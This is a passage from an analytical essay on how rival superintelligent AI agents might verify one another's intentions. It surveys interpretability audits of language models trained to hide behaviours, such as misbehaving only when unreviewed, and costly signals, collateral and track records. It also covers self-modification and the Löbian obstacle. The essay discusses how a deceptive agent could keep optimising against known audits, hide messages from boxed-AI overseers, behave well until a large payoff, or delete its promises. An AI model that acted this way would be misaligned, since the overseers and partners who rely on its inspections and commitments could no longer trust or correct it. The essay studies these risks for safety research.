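That result is encouraging, but Anthropic notes that in its earlier experiments of this kind, the successful tools led the auditor to the training data responsible for the behaviour. A rival superintelligence is unlikely to provide that data, and no specific data might be responsible. Anthropic therefore tried a similar game without such data. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and the auditor had to find the single motivation behind them all. The auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the tool that describes activations in words, and in less than 3% with other tools. This is one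 of the closest tests so far to what B needs, because the auditor had to find a goal and not just a habit.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing tools more broadly, on 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation, and 58% of the time with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write the beginnings of many different texts for the target to continue, and needed no access to the target's internals.

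Tools that did use the internals helped less. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with conversation alone. In the hardest group, which had learned its behaviours from examples and then received this stronger training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. One tool pushed models' activations towards honesty, but it often made them admit to faults they didn't have.

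*Pando* (2026) suggests that some of the apparent success of interpretability may come from what models reveal about themselves in conversation. It used 720 models that made decisions according to randomly chosen rules. Some explained their rules truthfully, while others gave no explanation or a false one. When the explanations were truthful, asking the models worked at least as well as any method that examined their internals. When the explanations were missing or false, most of the methods that examined internals still failed to improve predictions. B's task would be harder because it can't know in advance whether A's explanation is true.

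Results also depend on how researchers plant the secret. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to teach small models three harmless quirks, including a fondness for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Interpretability tools still found the quirks much more easily in some models than in others. A quirk was often harder to find when the researchers had mixed it into the model's normal training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards. It was harder still to find when a model had learned the quirk from another model's answers.

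Two other methods did better, but the auditor had to know more. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a suspect model with a panel of other models and looks for features that only the suspect has. In one experiment, the suspects had been given hidden objectives, such as promoting an imaginary brand of mousse, and the feature for the hidden objective ranked first in all six runs. However, the researchers ranked features using conversations that brought out the objective. B would first have to find such conversations, and would also need a panel of models similar to A's.

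*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect hidden behaviour without knowing its trigger. The researchers trained five models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers, along with five honest models for comparison. They could not distinguish the two groups with ten kinds of prompting attack. They then trained each model on open examples of the bad behaviour, but allowed only 5% of its parameters to change. The models that already had the hidden behaviour began to show it in all contexts sooner than the honest models did.

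This method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. The open model Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When training could change only 5% of the parameters, the model learned to do this openly 64% as well as it did with no restriction. Under the same limit, it did not learn at all to lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs, two behaviours it wasn't known to have. This is some evidence against the worry raised in *Would this change your answer?* (2026) that success with planted secrets may not carry over to natural ones. But B would have to guess what A is hiding before writing the examples. Kane and colleagues have also not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

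### When an explanation counts as a proof

An explanation of a network usually describes what most of it does most of the time. To count as a proof, it must cover every input and account for everything it leaves out. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) shows how to do this for some very small networks that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest.

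The explanation is that the network attends more to larger numbers, then copies whatever it attends to. To turn this into a proof, the researchers wrote programs that use the explanation to calculate a minimum accuracy from the weights. They also proved that these programs never overstate a network's accuracy, whatever its weights are. If the explanation doesn't cover some part of the network, the calculation assumes that this part lowers accuracy as much as it could.

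*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a verifier that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case guarantee. As with proof-carrying code, B wouldn't have to trust an explanation A supplied, because a bad explanation only produces a weak guarantee.

There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to try them all. Gross and colleagues compared this with 101 shorter methods, on 151 networks. Three of the methods show the pattern:

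| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Analyse the network's main parts separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use how attention grows with the size of a number | 70.2% | 2 million |

The first shortcut makes the proof about 4 million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. After that, even small reductions in length weaken the guarantee substantially. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate explanation gave stronger guarantees.

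The main difficulty is the small errors left over when an explanation describes each of three parts of the network almost perfectly. These errors might mostly cancel out in practice, but unless someone can explain why, the proof has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way. In one case, this assumption made the worst-case error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. Larger networks have many more layers in which this can happen. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up.

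A guarantee of average accuracy also can't rule out treachery. Even the 95.3% guarantee leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the network could do anything, and A needs only one of them to betray B. B would need a proof that covers every input that matters. B also couldn't yet say what to prove about a goal, because nobody knows how to write "wants peace" as a statement about weights.

Later work has strengthened the guarantees in some respects. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) look for a circuit, a small part of a network that behaves almost the same as the whole. They join the network to a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input, then use a checking program to prove that their outputs stay close for every input within a certain distance of the chosen examples. Circuits found by the usual method of testing samples stopped matching the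 network after tiny changes to the input. So far they have shown this only for image-recognition networks.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply similar checking programs to small language models to find how far a sparse autoencoder can depart from the network it is supposed to describe when someone replaces words with synonyms. For one layer of GPT-2, retraining the autoencoder cut the proven upper limit on this gap by about 90%. Even so, they could guarantee for only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features that they would remain among the strongest after such changes. Part of the problem is that GPT-2 itself changes its next-word prediction after 21% of single-word substitutions.

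Another approach is to aim for a good estimate instead of a proof, assuming that unexplained errors behave like random noise. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that this can work for networks with random weights. For trained or adversarially chosen networks, according to the paper, the estimator would probably need access to the process that produced them. B might get that access by training a network jointly with A, but not by receiving a finished one. It would also be dangerous for B to assume that the unexplained part of A's network is harmless noise, because that is where A would hide something.

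### Would superintelligent interpreters do better?

A superintelligent B would surely do better than today's auditors. In the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, the investigator often had the evidence it needed but failed to use it. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions and missed the cheating. A more intelligent investigator would make fewer such mistakes and could also invent better tools.

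Agents might also become easier to interpret. Marcellino expects the source code of a superintelligence to be a neural network, but somebody replied that this may no longer be true once AI has been improving itself for a long time. If being understood brings enough trade, agents will have a reason to rebuild themselves out of parts whose purpose is clear. Nobody knows whether general intelligence can be divided into such parts.

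One reason for pessimism is that today's auditors already know a lot about the systems they study. These are familiar kinds of network, trained largely on human writing, with secrets that people can easily put into words. A superintelligence with a different architecture might have goals that depend on concepts B has never needed. B could learn those concepts, but it would have no similar agents with known goals to check its conclusions against.

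A would also know B's methods. A model trained against an inspection method can become harder to read with that method. A could run every known audit on its own network and keep changing the network until it passed them all, while B might get only one chance to inspect the result. B could keep some of its methods secret, but A might guess them. So it is unclear which agent gains if both become more intelligent, though with undetectable backdoors it may well be A.

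B could ask for other opinions. Negozio (2025), in *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol*, proposes that superintelligences check one another in isolation. Several very different ones sit in separate boxes and cannot communicate with people or with each other. The protocol works roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence changes itself until it can prove that it is aligned, then submits the proof along with an automatic record of its hardware and software.
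2. The others judge the proof, without seeing one another's verdicts.
3. The largest group whose members consistently agree becomes the standard of truth. Its majority decides which verdicts were correct, and correct verdicts earn reputation.
4. A superintelligence may leave its box if it has a high reputation and several others with high reputations have accepted its proof.

Negozio compares this to a professor whose students say they missed an exam because of a flat tyre. The professor separates them and asks each one which tyre it was. Honest students will always agree, while two liars who guess at random will agree a quarter of the time and will almost never agree on 20 such questions in a row.

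The comparison is weaker for proofs, because a verdict is either yes or no, so there is only one way to be wrong. All the boxed superintelligences want to get out, so each might expect the others to accept flawed proofs, and they could then agree on the wrong answer without communicating. Negozio replies to a related worry, that they might all adopt a false definition of alignment, by pointing out that there are endless false definitions and only one true one to agree on. That doesn't help if they all approve whatever gets them released. The protocol's memory limits are meant to stop them simulating one another, but an intelligent agent may not need a simulation to guess what another one wants.

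Negozio also assumes that the boxes never leak, that someone can build sufficiently different superintelligences, and that very intelligent agents converge on the truth. Even if these assumptions hold, somebody has to own the boxes and terminate any superintelligence caught hiding messages in its submissions, and rival agents with no authority above them have nobody to do this.

A and B could still use independent reviewers. Each might build a few and let them study A's network separately, in isolated environments that both sides guard. If the reviewers all found the same hidden plan, B would have good reason to believe them. But if the evidence fits several goals equally well, honest reviewers can agree on which one A has only if they start from the same assumptions. B would then have to decide whether those assumptions are true of A.

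## Costly signals, collateral and track records

B can learn A's intentions without looking inside A if A does something that would be worthwhile only for an agent that intends to keep its word. Economists call such an action a costly signal.

Michael Spence worked out in 1973 when a costly signal succeeds, using education as his example. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001) explains his model. Employers cannot tell which applicants are productive, and studying teaches nothing useful, but productive people find it easier. Suppose employers will pay $100,000 to someone they believe is productive and $50,000 to anyone else, and that a year of study costs productive people $10,000 and others $20,000. If employers pay the higher wage only after three years of study, a productive applicant spends $30,000 to gain $50,000. Anyone else would spend $60,000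 for the same gain, so only productive people study. Any requirement between two and a half and five years would separate the two groups in the same way.

The model also has an equilibrium in which education signals nothing about ability. If employers ignore education and pay everyone the same, nobody studies, so employers never see evidence that education could reveal ability. Two superintelligent agents with different origins might have trouble agreeing on which actions count as signals. A reader's comment on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a hypothetical world where constantly lying about small matters is the accepted way to signal honesty about large ones.

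### When deceivers gain more from trust

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used above, B's trust is worth 2 to an honest A, which will cooperate if B does, and 3 to a deceptive A, which will defect. A signal therefore distinguishes the two only if sending it lowers an honest A's payoff by at most 2 and a deceptive A's by at least 3.

Destroying resources cannot meet this condition, because both kinds of agent lose the same amount. If A burns 1, both kinds would be willing to do it. If A burns 2.5, only a deceptive A could gain overall. Spence's workers don't have this problem, because both kinds gain the same $50,000 from being believed.

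The condition does not require an honest agent to lose anything by signalling. Biologists long disputed this point. Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle held that honest signals, such as a peacock's train, have to be wasteful. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) tested the idea on 196 students in Budapest. Signallers of high or low quality tried to win a reward of 1,200 forints from receivers who could not see their quality. In some games, switching to the stronger signal cost low-quality signallers 1,500 forints and high-quality ones only 200. In others, it cost both groups the same. This difference affected honesty much more than the price that high-quality signallers paid, and honesty was very high even when the stronger signal earned high-quality signallers 100 forints. The comparison is a little uneven, since the price they paid varied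 by only 200 forints in total.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, proved a general version, in which an honest signal can have any cost, including a negative one. Verification therefore need not be costly for honest agents. A needs an action that costs an honest agent nothing but is costly for a deceptive one, and the obvious place to look is in what the two will do later.

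### Collateral

A could hand over collateral worth K, which it loses if it defects and is caught. If the chance of being caught is p, a deceptive A expects 3 − pK from defecting and 2 from cooperating. Collateral therefore deters defection when pK is at least 1. If p is 0.5, K must be at least 2, which is as much as the whole deal is worth to A. An honest A gets its collateral back, so it only goes without it temporarily.

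*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) distinguishes this binding effect from signalling. Binding works even if B learns nothing about A, because an agent that would otherwise have defected now does better by cooperating. But it works only if A's goals make it prefer keeping K to betraying B, so B still has to know roughly what A values.

B must also be able to detect a breach, and some are much easier to detect than others. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for an economy of AI agents, includes estimates of p for different checks. Comparing cryptographic hashes almost always catches an agent that swaps one output for another, but almost never catches one whose output has the right format and the wrong meaning. Having three agents do the same task catches this subtler cheating 33% to 67% of the time, and human reviewers catch it 70% to 90% of the time. If the gain from defecting is 1, K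 would have to be about 3 when p is 33% and about 1.1 when p is 90%. As p approaches 0, the collateral required grows without limit.

False accusations limit how much collateral an honest agent will risk. Suppose B catches half of all defections but wrongly accuses an honest A 10% of the time. Defecting raises A's chance of losing K by only 40 percentage points, so K must be 2.5, and an honest A loses 0.25 on average. If the false accusation rate were 40%, K would have to be 10, and an honest A would refuse the deal because it would expect to lose 4 on a deal worth 2. Raub's model has a similar upper limit on hostages when things can go wrong without anyone cheating.

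*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that AI agents could deposit computing time, or leave their payment in escrow until someone has verified their work. However, collateral can't be used elsewhere while it is locked up. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) finds that a larger deposit reduces temptation only if *a* is less than 1 − β, where *a* is what each unit of collateral could earn per period elsewhere and A values each period at β times the one before. For example, if β is 0.95 and a deposit of 100 could earn 8 per period, A loses 160 in earnings by leaving it in place forever but only 100 by forfeiting it, so the deposit gives A a reason to defect. Deals with a fixed end date would avoid much of this loss.

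### Who holds the hostage

Agents with no authority above them also have to decide who holds the collateral. A program like the Airlock could hold it, but only if the program controls the assets. If B holds the collateral, B may be tempted to keep it, a danger the economist Oliver Williamson called the expropriation hazard.

The ideal hostage is valuable to the agent that gives it and useless to the agent that holds it. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* illustrates this with a sale of rice. If the buyer pays a deposit, the seller has a new reason to cheat, since he can keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. If the buyer instead leaves his eldest son with the seller, the seller gains nothing by keeping him.

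Suppose A and B exchange deposits, each worth K to its owner and fK to its holder, and every defection is noticed. If A defects and keeps B's deposit, it gains 1 from the defection and fK from the deposit, but loses its own deposit, worth K. The deposits therefore deter A only if (1 − f)K is at least 1. If a deposit is worth half as much to its holder as to its owner (f = 0.5), K must be at least 2. If it is worth 90% as much, K must be at least 10. If it is worth the same to both, no deposit is large enough.

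Superintelligent agents would have difficulty choosing suitable collateral. Energy and computing hardware are useful for almost any goal, so B can be fairly sure that A values them, but B could use them too and so has a reason to keep them. Something that only A values would make a better hostage if B could be sure that A valued it. Friedman describes how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's son William as a guarantee that John would surrender a castle. John broke the agreement and replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. An AI that offered a copy of itself as a hostage could replace it even more easily.

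Stephen then spared the boy, since killing him would have achieved nothing. So the threat to harm a hostage also has to be credible. One solution is to rig a data centre to destroy itself if A breaks the agreement, but both sides would have to trust the trigger.

Thomas Schelling suggested that damaging information could serve as collateral. In his example, a kidnapper wants to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner could confess to a crime, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, so that each can ruin the other. An AI could similarly give its rival a damaging secret, though it couldn't take the secret back after the deal ended.

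Some hostages work without anyone holding them. Raub gives the example of an employee who buys a house near a new job, which makes leaving expensive. Similarly, if A builds its factories to run on parts that only B makes, A would lose its supply by betraying B, and nobody would have to confiscate anything. B would have to check that A had no secret stockpile of parts and no way to make them itself.

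### Sunk costs and tied hands

Political scientists have studied similar devices in crises between states. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished between sinking costs, as when a leader pays to mobilise troops, and tying hands, as when a leader makes a public threat and will suffer at home for not carrying it out. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differ in two respects, when the cost falls and whether it depends on later conduct, which leaves room for two more:

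| | Cost is the same whatever A does later | Cost depends on what A does later |
|---|---|---|
| Paid in advance | Sunk cost: A destroys some of its resources | Reducible cost: A pays a deposit and recovers it by keeping its word |
| Paid later | Instalment cost: A has to maintain a foreign base for years | Tied hands: A suffers a loss only if it breaks its word |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only the costs in the right-hand column can help, because the others fall equally on honest and deceptive agents. When agents have no court to enforce their promises, a deposit is safer than a penalty due later, because A might also break its promise to pay the penalty. In Quek's experiments on how people judge credibility, reducible costs were the only kind that made a signal more convincing even when they were low.

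Sunk costs can make threats credible. Suppose A threatens to fight if B seizes an island. If A is bluffing, the island is worth 3 to it and it will give way when challenged. If A is serious, the island is worth 10 to it, and fighting would leave it with 2 on average. Being believed is then worth 8 to a serious A and 3 to a bluffing one, so only a serious A would gain by burning 5 to be believed. It is a little worrying that destroying resources can prove that a threat is sincere but not that a promise to cooperate is. On the other hand, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that many ways of proving intentions need the other side's help, and the target of a threat has little reason to give it.

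In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. But Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, observes that mobilising troops sinks costs and also ties hands, because it improves the chance of winning a war, and finds that leaders might then bluff. Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, argues that states usually avoid tying their hands because they might end up fighting the wrong war. Automatic retaliation has the same drawback, and according to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, unusual weather has brought nuclear forces close to launching by mistake.

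### Signs that are hard to fake

Some evidence is convincing even though it takes no extra resources to produce. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* describes how Jervis contrasted easily sent signals with indices, which either take too many resources to fake or are too much a part of what an actor is. Biologists use "index" similarly. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 10 Summary* explains that an index is reliable because an animal's size, strength or age physically limits the display it can perform.

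The clearest indices reveal ability. An AI that solves a very hard problem shows that it can solve such problems, and no weaker agent could fake this. B would usually be more reassured to learn that A cannot attack, but a strong agent can pretend to be weak. Honesty is even harder to show this way, because a deceptive agent with the same abilities can perform any display that an honest one can.

*The Handicap Principle Is an Artifact* (2022) argues that the sharp line between indices and signals that can be faked comes from the models biologists use, and that cost is only one of several things that prevent deception. That seems right for AI agents too. A could probably fake almost any single sign, but making the fake agree with satellite images, trade records and other agents' memories is much harder.

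### Track records and the patient deceiver

People mostly decide whom to trust by looking at past behavior. Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times. If A is honest and cooperates throughout, it earns 200 points. If A is a patient deceiver, it cooperates 99 times, defects in the last game and earns 201. If B initially thought the two types were equally likely, it should still think so after 99 games, because both types would have behaved identically up to that point.

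The record still has some value to B, because B earns 198 before the last game and loses only 1 in it. A deceiver that behaves well for long enough is a good partner for most of that time. But if the 100th game is 1,000 times as large as the others, B loses 1,000, far more than it earned before.

*The Confidence Game* (2026) finds the same problem in a model of people delegating tasks to an AI agent that reports how confident it is. In the final period, the agent has no future business to protect. If its reputation is good enough that the user will delegate after a confident report, every strategic agent gives one whatever it knows, so a good reputation creates the incentive to misreport.

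Cooperation is easier to sustain when there is no fixed final game. If A values each game at 0.9 of the one before, defecting today would gain it 1 but lose it future cooperation worth 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 18, so A keeps cooperating for purely selfish reasons. It will defect when a single game is more than 18 times the usual size, which Raub would call a golden opportunity. It may also defect if, like the gunslingers described earlier, it can eliminate B with one betrayal. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* predicts that such opportunities will undermine reputation among agents with long-term plans, since most of them would be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later.

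In the games above, good behaviour over small things earns 2 each time, so a deceiver has reason to continue it even if it is weak evidence. One reader argued that fewer deceivers will bother with good behaviour if it is weak evidence, which will make it stronger evidence again. This would be true if good behaviour were a sacrifice.

### Splitting the stakes

The same reader suggested, more promisingly, that agents could use their early dealings to arrange to settle important matters through many small interactions instead of a few large ones.

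Suppose A and B divide one Prisoner's Dilemma into 100 steps, each with payoffs a hundredth of the size, and stop dealing with each other after any defection. Defecting gains A 0.01 but loses it 0.02 for every step that remains, so A is tempted only at the last step. But if both expect defection at step 100, they have nothing to lose by defecting at step 99, and so on back to the first step. A small amount of collateral can prevent this by removing the temptation at the last step. If a defection has a 50% chance of being caught, A has to post only 0.02, compared with 2 for the undivided deal.

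Exchanging in small steps is one of the least demanding arrangements for agents that don't trust each other, but it only reduces what A can gain by breaking the deal, not what A can gain by attacking. If A and B dismantle their weapons one at a time, each step looks small, yet at some point one of them may become able to destroy the other. After that, the size of the next step no longer matters. Some things also can't be divided, such as a secret that is useful only when complete.

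*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent can also inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. It proposes giving agents separate credentials for different kinds of work and capping the value of their transactions until they have earned more trust. Caps delay the reward for deception, which deters an agent only if it values later rewards much less than immediate ones. At a discount factor of 0.9 per period, a prize 100 periods away is worth less than 0.003% of its value today. At 0.999 it is worth about 90%, and a superintelligent agent might well be that patient.

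### Sharing reputations

An agent loses more by betraying another if other agents hear about it. Suppose A would gain an extra 100 by betraying B, but 51 other agents would each respond by refusing a deal worth 2 to A. A would lose 102, so it does better by staying honest. Agents can also vouch for one another. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* gives the example of an agent that cannot assess a very different one, but trusts an intermediary that can. A chain of intermediaries becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If each link is 90% reliable and the links fail independently, a chain of two is 81% reliable and a chain of ten is about 35% reliable.

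Shared reputations require agents to keep the same identity, and software can easily take a new name. Trading partners can require newcomers to post collateral or start with small deals, but this burdens honest newcomers too. In a world with only three or four superintelligences, they would all know who had betrayed whom, but there might be too few left to punish the culprit, especially if it had just taken over its victim's resources.

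### Costs that would still differ

Lying is hard for most people because they have to remember their stories and control their expressions. A deceptive superintelligent agent might find it almost effortless to behave exactly as an honest one would. Any test of skill, patience or willingness to make sacrifices would then be about equally hard for honest and deceptive agents.

Preparing a betrayal is different because it can require physical things that an honest agent doesn't need. A may have to build weapons, stockpile the parts it buys from B, and hide all of this. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* calls the relative difficulty of hiding and detecting intentions a fundamental open question, and another of its readers guesses that detection may be easier. The cryptographic backdoors described earlier suggest that hiding is easier in a network's weights, but a factory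 is harder to hide. So B might learn more by watching what A builds than by studying how A behaves, unless A can win without building anything unusual.

Betraying B would also still bring losses that keeping the commitment would not. A would lose its collateral, its trade with B and perhaps its trade with everyone else, however intelligent it was. These losses deter A only if they outweigh what it could gain. If A could seize everything B owns, and B had a 50% chance of punishing it, A would have to risk losing twice B's wealth, which is more than an equally wealthy agent could pledge.

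Such agents could instead make sure that neither can defeat the other in a single attack. If each keeps enough weapons to retaliate after any attack, each side's factories and data centres serve as hostages without being handed over, roughly as in nuclear deterrence. This would work less well against an AI that had hidden copies of itself and enough equipment to rebuild.

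## Self-modification and successors after an inspection

B learns from an inspection only what A is like at a single moment, whereas collateral and the threat of retaliation restrain A for as long as they are in place. Suppose B inspects A at noon and correctly finds that its program will keep the truce. B also needs to know what A will do at midnight, and by then A may be running a different program.

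The result can go out of date in four ways:

- A deliberately rewrites its own code, perhaps to become faster, perhaps to remove the promise.
- A learns from experience, and by midnight it behaves differently without ever having decided to change.
- A leaves its own program alone but builds a successor that has made no promise.
- Before noon, A arranged something in the outside world that will later change it or force its hand, such as a timer that reinstalls an older version.

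When A rewrites itself or builds a successor, the program that B inspected makes the decision, so B can examine the rule it will use. Learning also follows a rule, but its outcome depends on data that nobody has seen yet. The timer is not part of the program, so B cannot find it by inspecting the program.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that no general method can show that a certificate issued at one time will still hold later. He treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into the next, and applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe under that rule. No algorithm can determine, for every safe system, whether it will still be safe after its next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

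Some promises can hold even if A later modifies itself. If all of A's messages must pass through a fixed filter, A will never send a forbidden message, however much the rest of it changes. Gumbau Mezquita regards such shields as sacrificing generality, speed or exactness, but B may be happy for A to make that sacrifice.

### The Löbian obstacle

A could accept a change only after proving that the new version will keep the truce. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) showed in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* that an agent with this rule has trouble approving even a copy of itself. The "tiling" in the title refers to a property that each version of an agent passes on to the next.

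Suppose A acts only if it can prove, in a proof system T, that the action keeps the truce. A is considering a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

1. To approve the successor, A must prove in T that whatever the successor does will keep the truce.
2. A can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the point of building it is that it will think of things A hasn't. A knows only that the successor will act on proofs in T.
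3. A therefore needs to prove in T that if T proves an action keeps the truce, the action really does keep it.
4. This has to hold for every action, including bombing B. But by Löb's theorem, T would then also prove that bombing B keeps the truce, which a sound system never does. So A cannot approve the successor.

A can't certify from inside T that T is trustworthy, even if nothing is wrong with the successor. A could approve a successor if it had already checked every action the successor could take, but that successor could never act on its own discoveries.

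### Ways around it

A can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let T₁ be T with an extra axiom that everything T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent using T₁₀₀ can approve one using T₉₉, which can approve one using T₉₈. If A starts with T₁₀₀ and rewrites itself daily, it will run out of systems in just over three months. This is safe for B, because A then stops changing, but A might not want to accept such a limit.

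Another way to avoid the problem is to require a program to prove less. In *Working through a small tiling result*, a program must ensure that it and all its successors will accept chocolate when offered it. It cannot prove this about every later version, for the reason above. The post instead tests whether a program accepts chocolate and accepts only successors that provably pass the same test. The program can easily prove that it passes, because its code makes it look for such a proof before accepting any successor. It never has to prove that the later proofs will be correct, although an outside verifier must assume they will be to conclude that the whole chain will accept chocolate.

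The post calls this solution brittle. For example, the program rejects a harmless successor that accepts others after proving only that a proof of their goodness exists. Löb's theorem does make all versions of the new test equivalent, as a reader realised after first worrying that agents with different versions might distrust each other.

Agents could also settle for high probability instead of proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The best-known probabilistic system is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. It gives mathematical claims probabilities that work like market prices, and adjusts them so that no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. In the long run, a logical inductor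 learns to trust its future self. If it learns that it will later consider a claim 80% likely, it considers the claim about 80% likely now. However, its early beliefs can be almost anything, and it is far too slow to use.

Small doubts add up here as they do in a chain of intermediaries. If each change carries an independent 0.1% risk of breaking a promise, the promise has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 changes. A reader of the chocolate post suggested requiring more confidence at each step. If the permitted risk starts at 1% and halves every time, the total never exceeds 2%. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids full self-proof by requiring only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, which might be enough for a truce with an end date.

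Demski and colleagues study agents that maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs. They say one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. An agent that chooses its entire policy this way never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that it is rewarded only for its behaviour, because it could get the same gains by acting differently without rewriting itself.

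No realistic agent can plan for every situation in advance, so the paper proves a second result for an agent that decides as it goes. This result needs much stronger assumptions. Each modification may change only one other choice, and the agent must be able to judge how good its choice will be before knowing what it is. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

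*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces that foresight with learning. As the agent's estimates improve, the average advantage it sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero. That would not reassure B much, because the average can be tiny even if A sees a large advantage in rewriting itself on the day B disarms. One version of the theorem also requires the agent to keep trying every combination of its ordinary actions forever, though less and less often, which is alarming if breaking the truce is one of those actions. The case of a successor that forms its own beliefs is still open.

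### Checking another agent's rule for updates

B also runs into the Löbian obstacle if it insists on proving that A's rule is reliable. Suppose A accepts a change only if Peano Arithmetic proves that the new version will keep the truce. B can prove this rule reliable if it uses a stronger system that assumes Peano Arithmetic is sound. But if A's and B's proof systems each proved the other consistent, each would also prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem both would be inconsistent.

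B could assume that Peano Arithmetic is sound, as nearly all mathematicians do. The risk of being wrong is tiny compared with B's other risks. The obstacle is a real logical limit, but it mainly affects agents that act only on what they have proved.

A can also make the problem easier by never replacing the part of itself that checks updates. B inspects that checker once, and the checker controls every change to the rest of A. The checker never has to approve another checker, so it never has to prove that its own proof system is sound. This is the same idea as the Airlock, with A's own code as the protected asset.

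The checker will still have to reject some good updates. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no program that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. Their proof uses the same trick as Melo and colleagues, with an update that does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Randomness doesn't help, because a computer could turn a checker that is right two thirds of the time into one that is always right by working through every possible sequence of coin tosses. Even finding a single improvement in a list of proposals is impossible in general.

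B may not mind the missed improvements, but A has reason to, especially if its rivals are improving without any such restriction.

In practice, developers usually test updates for a limited time instead of demanding proofs. Moser and colleagues show that a checker can then reliably find improvements in the test score. They also construct a series of updates that each raise the test score but lower the true score. If each test lasts an hour, every new version might behave slightly better in the first hour and slightly worse afterwards. Comparing the latest version with the original on the same test wouldn't expose the decline, because the latest version does score higher.

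### Why goals last longer than promises

B might hope that A won't want to change its goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that most agents will try to preserve their goals, because they judge any proposed change by the goals they have now. His example is an agent that loves books and could be changed to enjoy burning them. The changed agent would be happy, but the present one refuses because it foresees the burnt books. Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called the tendency goal-content integrity.

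An agent that tries to keep its goals may still fail, since learning could alter them by accident and a successor could turn out differently than planned. But the argument gives B some reason to expect A's goals to be more stable than the rest of its program.

Unfortunately, the same argument implies that A will delete promises that interfere with its goal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose B inspects A, finds a program that will cooperate, and cooperates first. A now gets 3 instead of 2 if it deletes the part of its program that makes it cooperate. If A only wants a high payoff, deleting the promise serves its goal, so protecting that goal gives A no reason to keep the promise.

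Demski and colleagues point out a weakness in the two most popular decision theories, causal and evidential decision theory. An agent that follows either one may wish it could commit to a threat that would hurt the agent itself if carried out. But under either theory, it should not carry out the threat once the other side has defied it. The same problem arises with a promise that the agent would lose by keeping.

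An updateless agent is more dependable. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands on heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An updateless agent that sees heads pays the $10, because a policy of paying earns $45 on average. It would keep a promise to B for similar reasons, even after B has done its part.

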